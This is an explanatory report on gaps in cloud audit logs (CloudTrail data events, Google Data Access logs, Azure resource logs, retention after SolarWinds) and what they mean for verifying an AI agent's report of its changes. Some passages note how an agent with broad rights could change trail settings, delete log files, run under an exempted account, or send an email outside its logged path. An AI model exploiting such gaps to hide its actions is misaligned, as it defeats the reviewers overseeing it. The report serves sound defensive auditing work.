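# Coverage gaps in cloud audit logs and what they mean for records of AI agents' changes

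## What a cloud audit log records and what it means for a record to be complete

An audit log records each action taken in a service, along with the account that took it, the time and the target. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry *audit log* defines it as "a chronological record of system activities". The large cloud providers each keep one for their customers. Amazon Web Services (AWS) calls its log CloudTrail, and Google calls its own Cloud Audit Logs, which Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview* describes as a way to answer "who did what, where, and when?" These logs do not hold every action, and some actions appear only if the customer switches the logging on, pays for a higher tier or looks before the entries expire. The gaps matter in a new way now that AI agents change cloud systems on people's behalf, because the provider's log is often the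 only thing to check an agent's own report of what it did against.

Suppose a company asks an agent to tidy its storage in Amazon S3, the AWS service that keeps files, or "objects", in containers called buckets. An agent here is an AI system that carries out a task by calling tools and services, and so changes things outside itself. An hour later the agent reports that it created an archive bucket, tightened the access policy on an old bucket, copied 400 old reports into the archive and deleted the originals, deleted 60 duplicates, and set a rule that removes temporary files after 30 days. An agent change record is an account like this one of everything the agent created, altered, deleted or sent. A security reviewer wants to check it against CloudTrail.

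The company and its agent are invented, but AWS documents what its log would record. Under a new AWS account's default settings, the reviewer will find entries for the new bucket, the policy change and the rule, but none for the 400 copies or 460 deletions.

### From a call to a log entry

The agent did everything in S3 through API calls, which are requests in a fixed format from one program to another. A person clicking through the AWS web console triggers the same kind of calls, and AWS states that CloudTrail records them from any client. Each call goes to an endpoint, the server that takes S3 requests for one geographical region. S3 checks whose credentials came with the call and whether that account has permission for the request. It then carries out or refuses the request and sends a description of the event to CloudTrail.

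CloudTrail can store that description in more than one place. Every account has an Event history from the day it opens, which is a searchable list of the past 90 days of management events (defined below). Each region has its own list, so a reviewer who searches only Oregon will not see a bucket that the agent created in Frankfurt. A customer who wants to keep events for longer, or to record other kinds of event, sets up a "trail", which delivers log files to a bucket the customer chooses. AWS's *How CloudTrail works* gives the average delivery delay as about five minutes but does not guarantee it; AWS's *Logging options for Amazon S3* gives five minutes for data events and fifteen for management events. A reviewer who checks the moment the agent finishes may therefore find events missing that appear later.

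One call can also produce several log entries. When an agent uses CloudFormation, AWS's service for building systems from a template, to create a stack, CloudFormation makes further calls to other services on the agent's behalf, and CloudTrail records those too. The invokedBy field identifies the service that made them. One line in the agent's change record may therefore correspond to a dozen entries in the log.

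The usual standard for what an audit log entry should contain is the NIST control AU-3, reproduced on Tarleton State University's *AU-3* page. It requires each record to establish what type of event occurred, when and where it occurred, its source and outcome, and who or what was involved. CloudTrail entries have fields for all of these.

A sample entry in AWS's *CloudTrail log file entries for Amazon S3 and S3 on Outposts* shows how the fields fit together. The action is PutBucketAcl, which sets the list of who may use a bucket. The identity field gives a user called myUserName, the AWS account number and the access key used for the request. The request was made to S3 in the Oregon region at 03:22:33 UTC on 1 February 2019. Its parameters contain the new access list, which gives the bucket's owner full control. They also include the target bucket's name, which AWS has blanked in the sample.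 There is no error code, as expected for a successful request. The entry ends with identifiers for the request and for the log entry. S3 also returns request identifiers to the caller, so an agent that keeps them can match each line of its change record to one entry in the log.

The entry leaves out some information a reviewer might want, including the reason for the change. It shows the new access list but not the old one, so to learn what changed, the reviewer needs an earlier entry or another copy of the settings. The entry also identifies the owner of the credentials, so if the agent uses an employee's access key, the employee's name appears. A field for the calling software may hint that an agent was involved, but the client fills in that field, so it may be inaccurate.

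### Management events and data events

A management event, also called a control-plane event, is a log entry for an action on a resource itself, such as creating a storage bucket or changing its permissions. A data event, or data-plane event, is an entry for an action on a resource's contents, such as reading or deleting a file. AWS CloudTrail records management events by default. According to AWS's *Logging data events*, it records data events only on request and for an additional charge. Google divides its log similarly. Customers cannot turn off its Admin Activity log, but its Data Access log is off until they enable it, except for the BigQuery database service.

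Despite their name, data access logs can record changes as well as reads. Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs with Cloud Storage* lists creating, moving and deleting objects under Data Access, so a customer who leaves these logs off loses more than the record of who looked at what. AWS's *WKLD.07*, a piece of security guidance, describes management events as those that "create, modify, or delete resources". Here "resources" includes buckets but not the files in them, which a hurried reader could miss. The same guidance warns that management events do not capture reads or writes of individual objects, and it recommends data events for any bucket with sensitive contents. A log without data events can therefore miss changes that someone checking an agent's change record needs to see.

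The line between the two kinds is not always where one would expect. In Google's storage service, changes to who may open an existing object go into the Admin Activity log, but changes to the object's other metadata go into the Data Access log. AWS's *Amazon S3 CloudTrail events* lists HeadBucket as a data event, even though the call is addressed to a bucket and not to anything in it. The only safe way to classify a call is to look it up in the provider's list.

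### Five ways an action can be missing

1. The service produces no event for the action. When the agent's 30-day rule starts removing temporary files, CloudTrail will record none of the deletions, because S3 applies such rules through internal endpoints and CloudTrail captures only requests to external ones, as AWS's *How S3 Lifecycle interacts with other bucket configurations* explains.
2. The event is default-off: the service does not record it until the customer switches the recording on. The agent's 460 deletions are an example.
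3. The event needs a higher logging tier, meaning a licence or price level that decides which events a customer's log contains and how long the service keeps them. At the time of the Storm-0558 intrusion of 2023, Microsoft 365 customers needed a premium licence to get MailItemsAccessed, the event showing that someone had accessed messages in a mailbox.
4. The service recorded the action, but the entry has outlived its retention period, the time for which the service keeps it. The creation of the archive bucket drops out of Event history after 90 days.
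5. The entry got lost before it reached the log. S3 offers a second, separate record called server access logs, and AWS's *Logging requests with server access logging* warns that the record of a particular request might never arrive.

All five cases look the same to the reviewer because the search returns no results, just as it would if the agent had never taken the action. To tell these cases apart, the reviewer has to check the provider's documentation and the account's settings as they stood on the day in question.

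What a customer can do about a gap depends on the kind of gap and, mostly, on when they act. Switching on data events or buying a higher tier helps only with later actions. AWS's *How can I audit deleted or missing objects* tells customers who have already lost a file that they receive logs only for events that happened after they enabled logging. The customer therefore has to decide on both before the agent starts. Expiry is easier to deal with, because a customer can set up a trail that copies entries to a bucket and keep them there indefinitely.

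No CloudTrail setting can record an action for which the service produces no event. CloudTrail therefore never records deletions made by a lifecycle rule (the general name for rules like the agent's). The S3 server access logs do, but AWS delivers them on a "best-effort" basis and says that customers should not treat them as a full accounting of requests, so a given deletion will probably appear there but may be missing. Google's audit logs also omit lifecycle deletions, and they do not track access to public objects. Providers do fill some of these gaps, so an analyst working on an older incident needs the documentation from that time. For example, until July 2024 CloudTrail recorded only bucket-level actions for S3 Express One Zone, a separate class of S3 storage. AWS's *Amazon S3 Express One Zone now supports logging of all events* (2024) announced logging of object reads and writes.

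Losses in transit are the hardest to plan for, though they can sometimes be detected. A CloudTrail entry can include an "addendum" marking an event that arrived late, that AWS has corrected, or that a service could not log because of an outage. AWS says such outages are exceptionally rare. For the server access logs, customers have a cruder check. AWS notes that their usage reports, which are kept with the billing records, may include requests that appear in no delivered log.

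### An entry can exist and still not be enough

Finding an entry shows only that the service recorded the action. The reviewer also has to check whether the entry contains enough detail and whether it will still exist for later reviews.

Bulk deletion in S3 shows how much the first two can differ. A call named DeleteObjects removes many files at once, and the web console uses it by default. Until June 2025, CloudTrail logged that call as a single event that listed the caller and the bucket but none of the files, as AWS (2025) acknowledged when it changed the behaviour. Even a customer who had paid for data events could see only that the agent had deleted something from a bucket, not whether it was 60 duplicates or the company's contracts. CloudTrail now adds an entry for each file. Customers can filter those entries out, and some presumably will, since AWS charges for data events.

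Log entries can also have smaller gaps in detail. According to AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events*, if the request parameters exceed 100 KB, CloudTrail omits the field's contents entirely rather than trimming them. Some fields about the context of a request exist only in event data stores, a paid form of storage within CloudTrail. Two accounts can hold different records of the same event. If an outside account uses an email address to give someone rights to an object in a bucket, that account's copy of the entry includes the address. The bucket owner's copy shows that the outside account made the call, but not the address or the rights it gave.

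The most important details to record about an agent's action are those that determine its effect, such as the recipient of an email. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, calls these details effect-setting arguments and points out that a current draft internet standard for agent identity omits them from its seven minimum audit fields. A log that meets only that minimum could record that an agent sent an email without recording the recipient.

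The customer partly controls whether the entry survives. A trail's log files are objects in an ordinary bucket, so the customer can set a lifecycle rule that deletes them. An agent with broad permissions and instructions to clear out old files could delete them too.

### Completeness and integrity

Providers give customers a good way to detect tampering. A record has integrity if no entry has been altered or removed since it was written, and AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity* describes how a customer can test for this. CloudTrail computes a hash of each log file it delivers, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. Every hour it writes a digest file with the hashes of that hour's log files and signs it with a private key. Each digest also contains the previous digest's signature, so the digests form a chain. The check can detect that a log file was edited, because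 its hash no longer matches, or deleted, because the digest still lists it. The customer has to turn this feature on and then run the check separately.

A record is complete when every action in a stated scope appears in it, which an integrity check does not test. The agent's 460 deletions were never logged, so CloudTrail had no entries for them to hash. The reviewer could run the integrity check and see it pass, but still have no evidence of the deletions.

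Zhao gives a constructed teaching example of the same thing in an agent's own log. An agent keeps a signed log in which each entry includes a hash of the previous one. The log passes verification and contains three external emails, but the company's mail gateway shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have dropped it, or a person may have used the same account; the signatures don't show which of these happened. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) cites this work and repeats the general point that a record written only by the audited party cannot establish that nothing is missing from it. That result rests on a formal argument.

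An independent record exposed the fourth email, meaning a record written by a system that the agent and its operating team do not control. CloudTrail can provide such a record for the storage agent because AWS writes the entries. However, the customer chooses which data events a trail collects, and an agent with administrator rights could change that choice. Changes to a trail do not affect CloudTrail's event history, but event history never contains data events.

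A reviewer who has both records can match them entry by entry in both directions, which is called reconciliation. Checking each log entry against the agent's change record reveals changes that the agent left out. Checking the agent's record against the log reveals changes that the agent reported but the log lacks. In that case, the agent may have reported something it never did, or the log may have one of the five gaps. If data events were off, the deletions missing from the log are not evidence against the agent.

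How much the reviewer can confirm therefore depends on the scope of the claim. Event history is a reasonable way to check that the agent created one bucket, changed one policy and set one lifecycle rule this morning, provided the reviewer looks in every region, within 90 days, and can tell the agent's credentials from everyone else's. To confirm that the agent deleted these 460 files and no others, the reviewer needs data events for every bucket the agent could reach, switched on before it started, with an entry for each file. If the claim also covers the temporary files that the agent's rule will remove next month, CloudTrail will not record those deletions under any setting.

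## 2013 to 2019: how data events came to be off by default

The agent's 460 deletions are missing from CloudTrail because AWS records data events only for customers who ask for them. This has been the default since AWS first offered data events in 2016. Google and Microsoft leave nearly the same kinds of events off by default. The providers' reasons are mostly volume and cost, which are good reasons not to record every action by default. They are weaker reasons not to record changes, and very weak ones for an agent's changes, which usually cost almost nothing to log.

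### AWS CloudTrail

All CloudTrail logging was off by default when AWS (2013) announced the service on 13 November 2013. Customers could turn it on from the web console in two clicks, and CloudTrail then delivered files listing the account's API calls to the customer's bucket. CloudTrail itself was free, but customers paid the normal rates for storing the files and for notifications. Until a customer turned it on, CloudTrail kept no record of the account's activity, including who had created or deleted its buckets.

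At first, CloudTrail did not record actions on individual S3 objects. Customers had server access logs for those, but according to AWS's 2016 blog post *CloudTrail Update*, the logs gave limited detail and could take several hours to arrive. Customers in financial services and other regulated industries were asking for faster, more detailed records that would show, for example, when a particular user opened sensitive files in one part of a bucket.

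AWS launched S3 data events on 21 November 2016 and gave CloudTrail's existing entries their present name, management events (AWS, 2016). From the start, data events, unlike management events, were collected only for the buckets that the customer specified. AWS charged $0.10 per 100,000 data events. The sample entry in AWS's blog post names the uploaded image file, the bucket and the account used.

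Customers specified the buckets with an event selector, a filter on a trail that sets which events it collects. Each selector could list up to 50 buckets, and the customer could limit any of them to files whose names began with a given prefix. A trail could have up to five selectors, so it could cover at most 250 buckets. The customer could also choose to record reads, writes or both.

This design suits a customer who knows where the sensitive files are, but it works less well for finding everything an account changed. Under the 2016 rules, somebody had to add each new bucket by hand, so the archive bucket the agent created would have gone unlogged even at a company that logged data events for all its existing buckets. In September 2017, AWS added an option that covers all present and future buckets (AWS, 2017). Customers can still list buckets by name, though, and a trail set up that way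 misses new buckets until somebody adds them.

The same year, AWS's *New – Amazon Web Services Extends CloudTrail to All AWS Customers* announced that CloudTrail would record management events in every account from the day it opened, without a trail. Customers could see the last seven days of these events in the Event history, which AWS (2017) extended to 90 days that December. The announcement lists data events as a key feature of CloudTrail, just below the new "always on" recording. A customer who stopped reading there could easily have concluded that S3 object activity was now recorded by default too. Further down, in the instructions for creating a trail, AWS notes that trails do not log data events by default.

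Because Event history never contains data events, a customer who pays for them has to look for them in the trail's log files. Event history is free, but according to AWS's *Working with CloudTrail event history*, a search can use only a time range and one other filter. A reviewer can search for the agent's user name or for bucket deletions, but has to download the results to combine the two. When AWS adds a new kind of event to a service, Event history contains it only from that day, so it takes 90 days to build up a full 90-day record of those events.

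AWS now has two kinds of event selector. Basic selectors cover objects in ordinary S3 buckets, tables in the DynamoDB database, and functions in Lambda, a service that runs small programs on demand. AWS lists dozens of other resource types that need an advanced selector, including parts of its services for building AI agents. Advanced selectors can also filter more finely, by the name of the call, whether it only reads, the resource, and the caller's identity.

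### Actions that no setting could record

A selector can only pick out events that the service produces, and AWS has added data events one service at a time. For example, AWS introduced the S3 Express One Zone storage class in late 2023, but CloudTrail could not record its object-level calls until July 2024, about seven months later.

Customers still have to turn on data events separately. S3 Express One Zone keeps its files in "directory buckets", and logging data events for these buckets requires an advanced selector. A trail with a basic selector for all S3 buckets, an option since 2017, will have no entries for files in directory buckets, even though the setting appears to cover them.

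The wait was much longer for Amazon SQS, a queue service that programs use to pass messages to one another. According to AWS's *Document history*, customers could first log data events on SQS messages on 16 November 2023, ten years and three days after CloudTrail's announcement. Until then, if a program used a queued message to instruct another program to issue a refund, no CloudTrail setting would have recorded who sent it. A reviewer checking an agent that works across several services therefore has to look up when data events became available for each one.

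CloudTrail only partly covered bulk deletion in S3. It had an event for bulk deletions, but until June 2025 the event did not name the deleted files. A help article on AWS's support site recommended either CloudTrail or the server access logs for tracing deleted files. In the comments, one user correctly pointed out that CloudTrail left out the names and suggested relying on the server access logs. Another replied, also correctly, that those logs are unfit for auditing because they are delivered only on a best-effort basis.

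### Google Cloud

Besides the Admin Activity and Data Access logs, Google Cloud has two other kinds of audit log. The System Event log records changes that Google's own systems make, such as adding a machine when traffic rises. The Policy Denied log records requests that Google refuses because they break a security policy. Google Cloud always writes the Admin Activity and System Event logs. It also writes Policy Denied logs by default and charges for storing them. Customers cannot switch off Policy Denied logs, but they can filter them out before storage.

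BigQuery is the only service whose Data Access logs are on by default, and customers cannot turn them off. However, according to Google Cloud's *Enable Data Access audit logs*, customers must switch on these logs for some parts of BigQuery, such as the interface for reserving computing capacity, as they would for any other service.

For other services, the customer chooses among three types of Data Access log. ADMIN_READ covers reading a resource's settings, DATA_READ covers reading its contents, and DATA_WRITE covers changing its contents. Someone checking an agent's changes in Google's storage service mainly needs DATA_WRITE. Copying a file both reads and writes data, so Google Cloud produces two log entries for it. A reviewer who compares the number of entries with the agent's report could think the agent made twice as many copies as it did.

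Customers can turn these logs on for a single project, a folder of projects or the whole organization. A project's administrator cannot turn off a log that the organization has turned on, but can exempt particular accounts from it. Google Cloud suggests this for internal testing accounts, and its sample settings exempt a service account, the kind of account that software uses. An AI agent will often run under a service account. If an administrator exempts that account because it fills the log with entries, the Data Access log will appear to be on but will omit everything the agent does. Exemptions are part of the project's access policy, so adding one should leave an entry in the Admin Activity log, where a reviewer can look for it.

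Google Cloud also produces no audit logs for resources open to all users, or to anyone with a Google account, and says this helps protect users' identities. Customers cannot change this. If an agent opens a bucket to the public by mistake, the Admin Activity log will show the permission change, but the audit logs will not show who then downloaded the files. Google Cloud recommends a separate set of usage logs for such cases.

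Even when the logs contain an entry, a reviewer may not be able to see it. Google's Logs Viewer role does not include access to Data Access logs, which require the Private Logs Viewer role. A reviewer should check which role they have before concluding that an agent deleted nothing.

### Azure, and the three compared

Microsoft Azure's Activity log records actions on resources themselves, such as creating a storage account or changing its settings, and is on by default for every customer. Actions inside a resource go into resource logs, formerly called diagnostic logs. Azure does not collect these until the customer creates a diagnostic setting, which specifies the categories of log to collect and where to send them. Reads, writes and deletions in file storage are separate categories, so a customer can collect writes and deletions without collecting reads.

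Each Azure resource needs its own diagnostic setting, so when an agent creates a storage account, that account has no resource logs unless the company has a policy that adds the setting automatically. AWS customers had much the same problem with new buckets before September 2017.

The defaults in force in 2026 are as follows.

| | AWS | Google Cloud | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| On by default | Management events | Admin Activity, System Event and Policy Denied logs; most BigQuery Data Access logs | Activity log |
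| Off by default | Data events | Data Access logs for other services | Resource logs |
| How to switch it on | Event selector on a trail | Audit settings for a project, folder or organization | Diagnostic setting on each resource |
| How to narrow it | By call, read or write, resource, or caller | By service and type of access; by exempting accounts | By log category |
| Where a deleted file appears | Data event | Data Access log (DATA_WRITE) | Resource log for storage deletions |

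All three providers record the deletion of a bucket or storage account by default, but they record the deletion of a file inside it only if the customer turns on that logging. This is strange from a reviewer's point of view, because the file may matter more than its container.

### What data events cost

AWS's current price list still gives the 2016 price for data events, $0.10 per 100,000, which comes to one dollar per million. A company whose buckets receive one billion requests a month would therefore pay:

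1,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000 × $0.10 = $1,000 a month

If the company logs only writes, its monthly bill depends on the share of requests that are writes. The bill would be $100 at 10 percent and $10 at 1 percent. A bucket that serves images to a website may well be at the low end. But a bucket that collects sensor readings could receive almost only writes, so the filter would save its owner very little.

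The $1,000 does not include storage or analysis. If an entry takes about 1.5 kilobytes, a billion of them take 1.5 terabytes. AWS estimates that log files typically shrink by a factor of five to ten when compressed, so storing the compressed files would cost a few dollars a month at ordinary S3 rates. Making the entries easy to search costs more. CloudTrail can send them directly, without a trail, to CloudWatch Logs, AWS's service for storing and searching logs. AWS charges $0.25 per gigabyte for delivery and $0.50 for taking the data in, so the same billion entries would cost about $1,050, before any charge for keeping them. Another option was CloudTrail Lake, which stores events in a searchable database, but AWS closed it to new customers on 31 May 2026.

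A company with two trails that collect the same data events pays for both copies. AWS also sells five-minute summaries of data events, which show things like error rates and the most frequent actions, but it charges for these on top of the full events, so they don't lower the bill.

The agent in the storage example made 400 copies and 460 deletions, which would have cost less than a tenth of a cent to log. Data events are expensive because of everyone else's traffic in the same buckets, but a customer can use an advanced selector to record only what the agent's account does.

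This is the cheapest way to log an agent, and for many companies it is probably better than what they have now. But if the agent obtains another account's credentials, or starts a program that runs under a different account, the filter discards those events. The reviewer also could not check whether somebody else deleted files from the same buckets that afternoon. Logging every write in every bucket the agent can reach avoids both problems and costs $100 a month for 100 million writes. For an agent with broad permissions, the wider filter seems worth the money.

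### Do the reasons support the default?

AWS and Google Cloud both give volume as their main reason for leaving these logs off by default. AWS describes data events as often high-volume, and Google cites the large amounts of data in Data Access logs. The volume can be enormous, and logging can itself add to it. When a Google customer turns on usage logs for a storage bucket, Google writes the usage data to a bucket, and each write produces a Data Access entry if that log is on.

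Volume is a better argument for leaving reads off than for leaving writes off, because reads far outnumber writes in many systems. All three providers can already record either one without the other. A provider can also keep this kind of log on permanently, as Google does for BigQuery. BigQuery may be easier to log than file storage, because one query can replace many separate file reads, but Google does not give this as its reason.

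Cost is closely tied to volume. After the first free copy, AWS charges $2.00 per 100,000 management events, twenty times the price of data events, but it can afford to give the first copy away because most accounts have relatively few management events. If AWS turned data events on for everyone at the present price, some customers would get large bills for logs they never asked for, and they would be right to complain. AWS could instead record deletions by default and give each account a free monthly allowance. Google already does something close to both. Its Policy Denied logs are on by default, though customers pay to store them, and it gives projects a free allotment of log storage, so a small project may be able to turn on Data Access logs for free.

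The best argument for leaving data events off by default is that the provider does not know which files matter. S3 handles a temporary file and a signed contract the same way, and the customer knows better which bucket needs a log. But customers are often wrong about this too. A company that logs too much wastes some money and can stop next month, but one that logs too little finds out after the files are gone, when no provider can produce the missing entries. The problem is worse with an agent, because the company may not know in advance which buckets the agent will touch.

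Google cites privacy as its reason for leaving public resources out of its audit logs. That makes sense for people who download a file from a public website and have no idea that the owner could see their name. But Google could keep the entry and remove the name, as it already does for some browser downloads, where it redacts the person's email and network address. AWS, by contrast, includes requests from anonymous users in CloudTrail. The privacy argument applies even less to an agent that changes a public file on the company's instructions. Google's wording of the exclusion makes no exception for such changes, so a company that lets agents edit public files should test what appears in its log.

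Google does not seem to think its own default is the best setting. Google Cloud's *Best practices for Cloud Audit Logs* recommends enabling Data Access logs when possible, because they help Google's support staff solve customers' problems. It also suggests that customers can probably save money by excluding these logs from development projects. That advice was reasonable when people did most of the work in those projects by hand, but it is riskier for a company that tests its agents there first, because early runs are when it most needs to compare an agent's report with what the agent did.

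### How many customers switch the logs on

The providers could count how many accounts have these logs on, but they do not seem to publish the figures. The closest evidence comes from code that customers have made public. In *Exploring Security Practices in Infrastructure as Code*, Verdet, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2023) examined 812 open-source GitHub projects that use Terraform, a tool for describing a cloud setup in text files. They collected the projects between September 2022 and April 2023, leaving out tutorials, coursework and projects with fewer than two GitHub stars. They then used an automated checker to test whether each project followed recognized security recommendations.

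Projects passed 15.4 percent of the logging and monitoring checks on AWS, 16.2 percent on Azure and 50.9 percent on Google Cloud. On AWS and Azure, this category had the second-lowest pass rate of the eight in the study. The developers did pay attention to some other security practices, passing 98.9 percent of the AWS checks against granting full administrator rights.

Google's higher figure calls for some caution because the checks differ between providers, and Google's include a group on PostgreSQL databases that produced both the five best and the five worst results in the category. Google projects also did badly on the two logging checks that came up most often, with network traffic logs switched on in 15.9 percent of cases and storage bucket access logs in 11.8 percent.

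We cannot determine from the study how many companies have data events on. The checks covered many kinds of logging settings, and a published project may be a demonstration with no valuable data. A project can also fail a check even when its logs are on, for example because an administrator switched them on for the whole organization somewhere the checker could not inspect. The true rate among large companies with security teams could be much higher than these figures suggest.

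Verdet and colleagues suggest two reasons for the pattern: providers' defaults strongly affect which practices people adopt, and people are more likely to adopt a practice that takes one line of code than one that takes a new block. They did not test either idea directly, but data events fit both well, since they are off by default, cost extra and take some effort to set up. AWS's support site also has an article on why S3 object-level actions do not appear in Event history, which suggests that a fair number of customers discover the default only when they look for an entry. A reviewer checking an agent's change record should look at the logging settings before the log.

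## 2020 to 2023: the SolarWinds intrusions and the first US rules on keeping logs

Logging settings determine whether a service writes an entry, but the entry must also be kept until someone needs it. In December 2020, US government agencies learned that Russian hackers had been in some of their networks for up to nine months. Some of those agencies had kept only 90 or 180 days of logs. The government then ordered agencies to keep most logs for 30 months. Most agencies missed the deadlines, and in May 2026 a new order cut the minimum to 12 months.

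### How a retention period works

An entry's retention period usually starts when the service adds it to the log, normally soon after the action. When the period ends, the service deletes the whole entry, even if no one has read it. If the period is 90 days, a company that waits a week before searching loses the oldest week of entries it could have searched.

Providers differ in how a longer retention period affects entries already in the log. Microsoft 365 sets each entry's lifetime when the entry is logged, based on the licence and retention policy then in force. Suppose a company has the standard licence, which keeps entries for 180 days, and an agent deletes a file from SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service, on 1 March 2026. If the company buys the premium licence on 1 June, new SharePoint entries will last a year, but the entry for the March deletion will still expire on 28 August.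 For the same reason, Microsoft's move from 90 to 180 days in October 2023 did not extend the life of older entries.

In Google Cloud, the retention period is a setting on the log bucket, the container that holds the entries. It applies to everything in the bucket, so a customer who lengthens it before old entries are deleted keeps those entries longer too. With either provider, lengthening the period does not recover deleted entries.

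AWS customers cannot extend Event history beyond 90 days, and a new trail records only events that happen after it is created. A customer who discovers a problem and has no trail can still download the past 90 days of events as a file. Doing this on the first day saves entries that would otherwise expire during the investigation.

The default periods below are based on figures from May 2024 for Microsoft 365 and from 2025 for Google and Azure, so anyone relying on them should check the providers' current pages.

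| Log | Contents | Default period | Can the customer lengthen it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Event history | Management events | 90 days | No |
| Google's _Required bucket | Admin Activity and System Event logs | 400 days | No |
| Google's _Default bucket | Policy Denied logs, and Data Access logs if switched on | 30 days | Yes, up to 3,650 days |
| Azure Activity log | Actions on resources themselves | 90 days | No |
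| Microsoft 365, standard licence | User and administrator actions | 180 days | Only with a premium licence |
| Microsoft 365, premium licence | The same, with some extra events | One year for email, SharePoint, OneDrive and sign-in records; 180 days for other services | Yes, up to one year, or 10 years with an add-on |

Google's two log buckets poorly serve someone checking an agent's changes. The record that an agent created a storage bucket lasts 400 days, but the record that it deleted the files inside lasts only 30, even though the customer had to switch that log on.

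### What the agencies could not find out

SolarWinds is a Texas company whose Orion software helps organizations monitor and manage their networks. Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service broke into the company and hid malicious code in Orion's updates, which gave it access to the networks of customers who installed them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has published two dates for the first break-in at SolarWinds. *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response* (2021) gives September 2019, while *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022) gives January 2019, citing the company's chief executive.

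The agencies' own logs needed to go back to March 2020, when the infected updates began to reach customers. By the time the security company FireEye discovered the campaign that December, the hackers had got into at least nine federal agencies and more than 100 companies and think tanks, according to KSTP's *SolarWinds hacking campaign puts Microsoft in the hot seat* (2021), an Associated Press report. They forged credentials to pose as legitimate users and took email and files from Microsoft's cloud. Investigators therefore had to distinguish the hackers' actions from those of the impersonated employees, which is hard without a long record of what the employees normally did.

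At the time, Microsoft's basic audit log and AWS's Event history both went back 90 days. An agency searching either one in mid-December 2020 would have reached back only to mid-September, missing nearly the first six months after the infected updates went out. With 180 days of logs, it would have reached mid-June and missed nearly three months. Microsoft's advanced tier kept email, SharePoint and sign-in records for a year, long enough to cover the whole period. But entries from March 2020 would have expired in March 2021, so an agency still investigating after that would have needed to copy them beforehand. GAO found some agencies still working on their response in January 2022.

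According to MeriTalk, agency officials told GAO that some agencies had kept their logs for 90 or 180 days and others had kept none. GAO concluded that these differences had limited the evidence that could be collected. House Oversight Committee Democrats (2022) quoted GAO's finding of "significant gaps in agencies' log data". Anne Neuberger, then deputy national security adviser, told the Associated Press that gaps in basic defences at some of the nine agencies had made it harder to determine what the hackers accessed, according to SecurityWeek. She was speaking of cyber defences in general, so she may have meant more than missing logs.

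Some agencies may also have lacked the log events they most needed. In *Questions for Brad Smith* (2021), a set of written answers to a House committee, Microsoft said that its basic log captured more than 400 kinds of event. For government customers, the advanced log added two more, for users accessing and sending mail items. An agency without the advanced log could look for suspicious sign-ins and account changes, but it had no event showing that someone had accessed particular messages, and keeping the basic log for longer would not have provided one.

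It is unclear how many agencies were in this position. The committee asked Microsoft what logging it provided to nine named departments and agencies, and Microsoft referred the question to the agencies' chief information officers. It is therefore hard to tell whether any one agency's questions about email went unanswered because it had a cheaper licence, because the log entries had expired, or for some other reason.

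### Who should have paid for the logs?

In April 2021, Microsoft offered federal customers of its government cloud a free one-year trial of the advanced log. Senator Ron Wyden was not satisfied, arguing that Microsoft had known for years about the technique the hackers used but had not set its default logging to capture the information needed to detect it. Representative Jim Langevin compared charging extra for security logs to selling cars with optional seat belts. He welcomed the offer but said it "buys us a year".

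Microsoft pointed out that customers do not always make security a priority. Its case was reasonable on retention, because customers with the basic log could export their entries through an API and keep them as long as they liked. The 90-day limit hurt only those who had not done so. Its case was weaker on the two mail events, which customers could not export because the basic log did not contain them. The free trial came after the intrusions, so it could not add those events to the 2020 records either.

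Better logs would have helped agencies work out afterwards what the hackers had taken, which is a stronger argument for them than prevention. They would not necessarily have stopped the hackers. Microsoft had its own full range of security products, but it discovered only after FireEye's warning that the hackers had also got into its systems and seen some of its source code.

### The 2021 rules

President Biden signed Executive Order 14028, on improving the country's cybersecurity, on 12 May 2021. Section 8 dealt with how agencies should create, keep and manage logs. That August, the acting director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, turned the section into detailed requirements in memorandum M-21-31, *Improving the Federal Government's Investigative and Remediation Capabilities Related to Cybersecurity Incidents* (Young, 2021). The memorandum required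 agencies to keep most types of log for 30 months, with 12 months in active storage, where staff can use them easily, and 18 months in cold storage, which is cheaper but slower to search. For Google Cloud logs, the active period was six months. Agencies had to keep full recordings of network traffic, which are enormous, for only 72 hours.

The memorandum sorted logs into four groups by how useful they are for detecting threats, and used these groups to define four maturity levels for agencies. An agency was at EL0, "not effective", if it did not fully meet the requirements for the most critical logs. It reached EL1 by meeting them and other rules, such as those on timestamps and access. EL2 added the two intermediate groups, and EL3 covered all four. Agencies had until August 2022 to reach EL1, February 2023 for EL2 and August 2023 for EL3.

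Young put the main cloud logs in the most critical group, including several that were off by default or cost extra. Agencies had to turn on all three types of Google Data Access log and collect Microsoft's audit log with its advanced features. The AWS requirements were less clear. They listed CloudTrail without distinguishing management events from data events, although a general entry for all cloud services called for logs of access to stored files. They also listed S3's server access logs, which AWS does not treat as a complete record.

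To address the integrity and completeness of logs, the memorandum required agencies to check log files against their hashes and to send an alert in near real time if logging stopped unexpectedly. Such an alert can reveal that an administrator or an agent has switched off a log, but only if the log was on to begin with, so Young also required agencies to verify that logging was active.

### Why most agencies missed the deadline

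All 23 civilian agencies in GAO's audit were due to reach EL3 by August 2023, but only three did: the Department of Agriculture, the National Science Foundation and the Small Business Administration. GAO's *Federal Agencies Made Progress, but Need to Fully Implement Incident Response Requirements* (2023) found three more at EL1, none at EL2 and 17 still at EL0. Seven agencies expected to reach EL3 between fiscal years 2024 and 2026, and ten gave no updated date.

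The EL0 count makes the agencies' logging look worse than it was. An agency stayed at EL0 until all its systems met the EL1 requirements, so an agency with one old system that could not produce the required logs got the same rating as one that had barely started. An official at one EL0 agency said it was 98 percent of the way to EL1.

The main obstacles were funding and technology. Seventeen agencies cited funding or other resource constraints, and 17 needed more storage. Twelve had technical problems, such as older systems, and eight were short of staff. One agency estimated that the work would take more than nine years without enough extra money for contractors. Officials at the Department of Agriculture and the Small Business Administration credited their success partly to work begun before the memorandum, which suggests that two years was not long enough for agencies that started later.

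An official at another agency gave figures that show the scale of the storage problem. The agency was collecting about 7 terabytes of logs a day and keeping them for a year. To comply, it would have to collect 70 terabytes a day. Ignoring compression, the total it would eventually hold would go from

7 × 365 = 2,555 terabytes

to

70 × 365 × 2.5 = 63,875 terabytes

or 25 times as much. The longer retention period accounts for a factor of 2.5, and the wider range of logs for the other factor of ten. This agency would therefore have struggled even if the government had left its retention period at one year.

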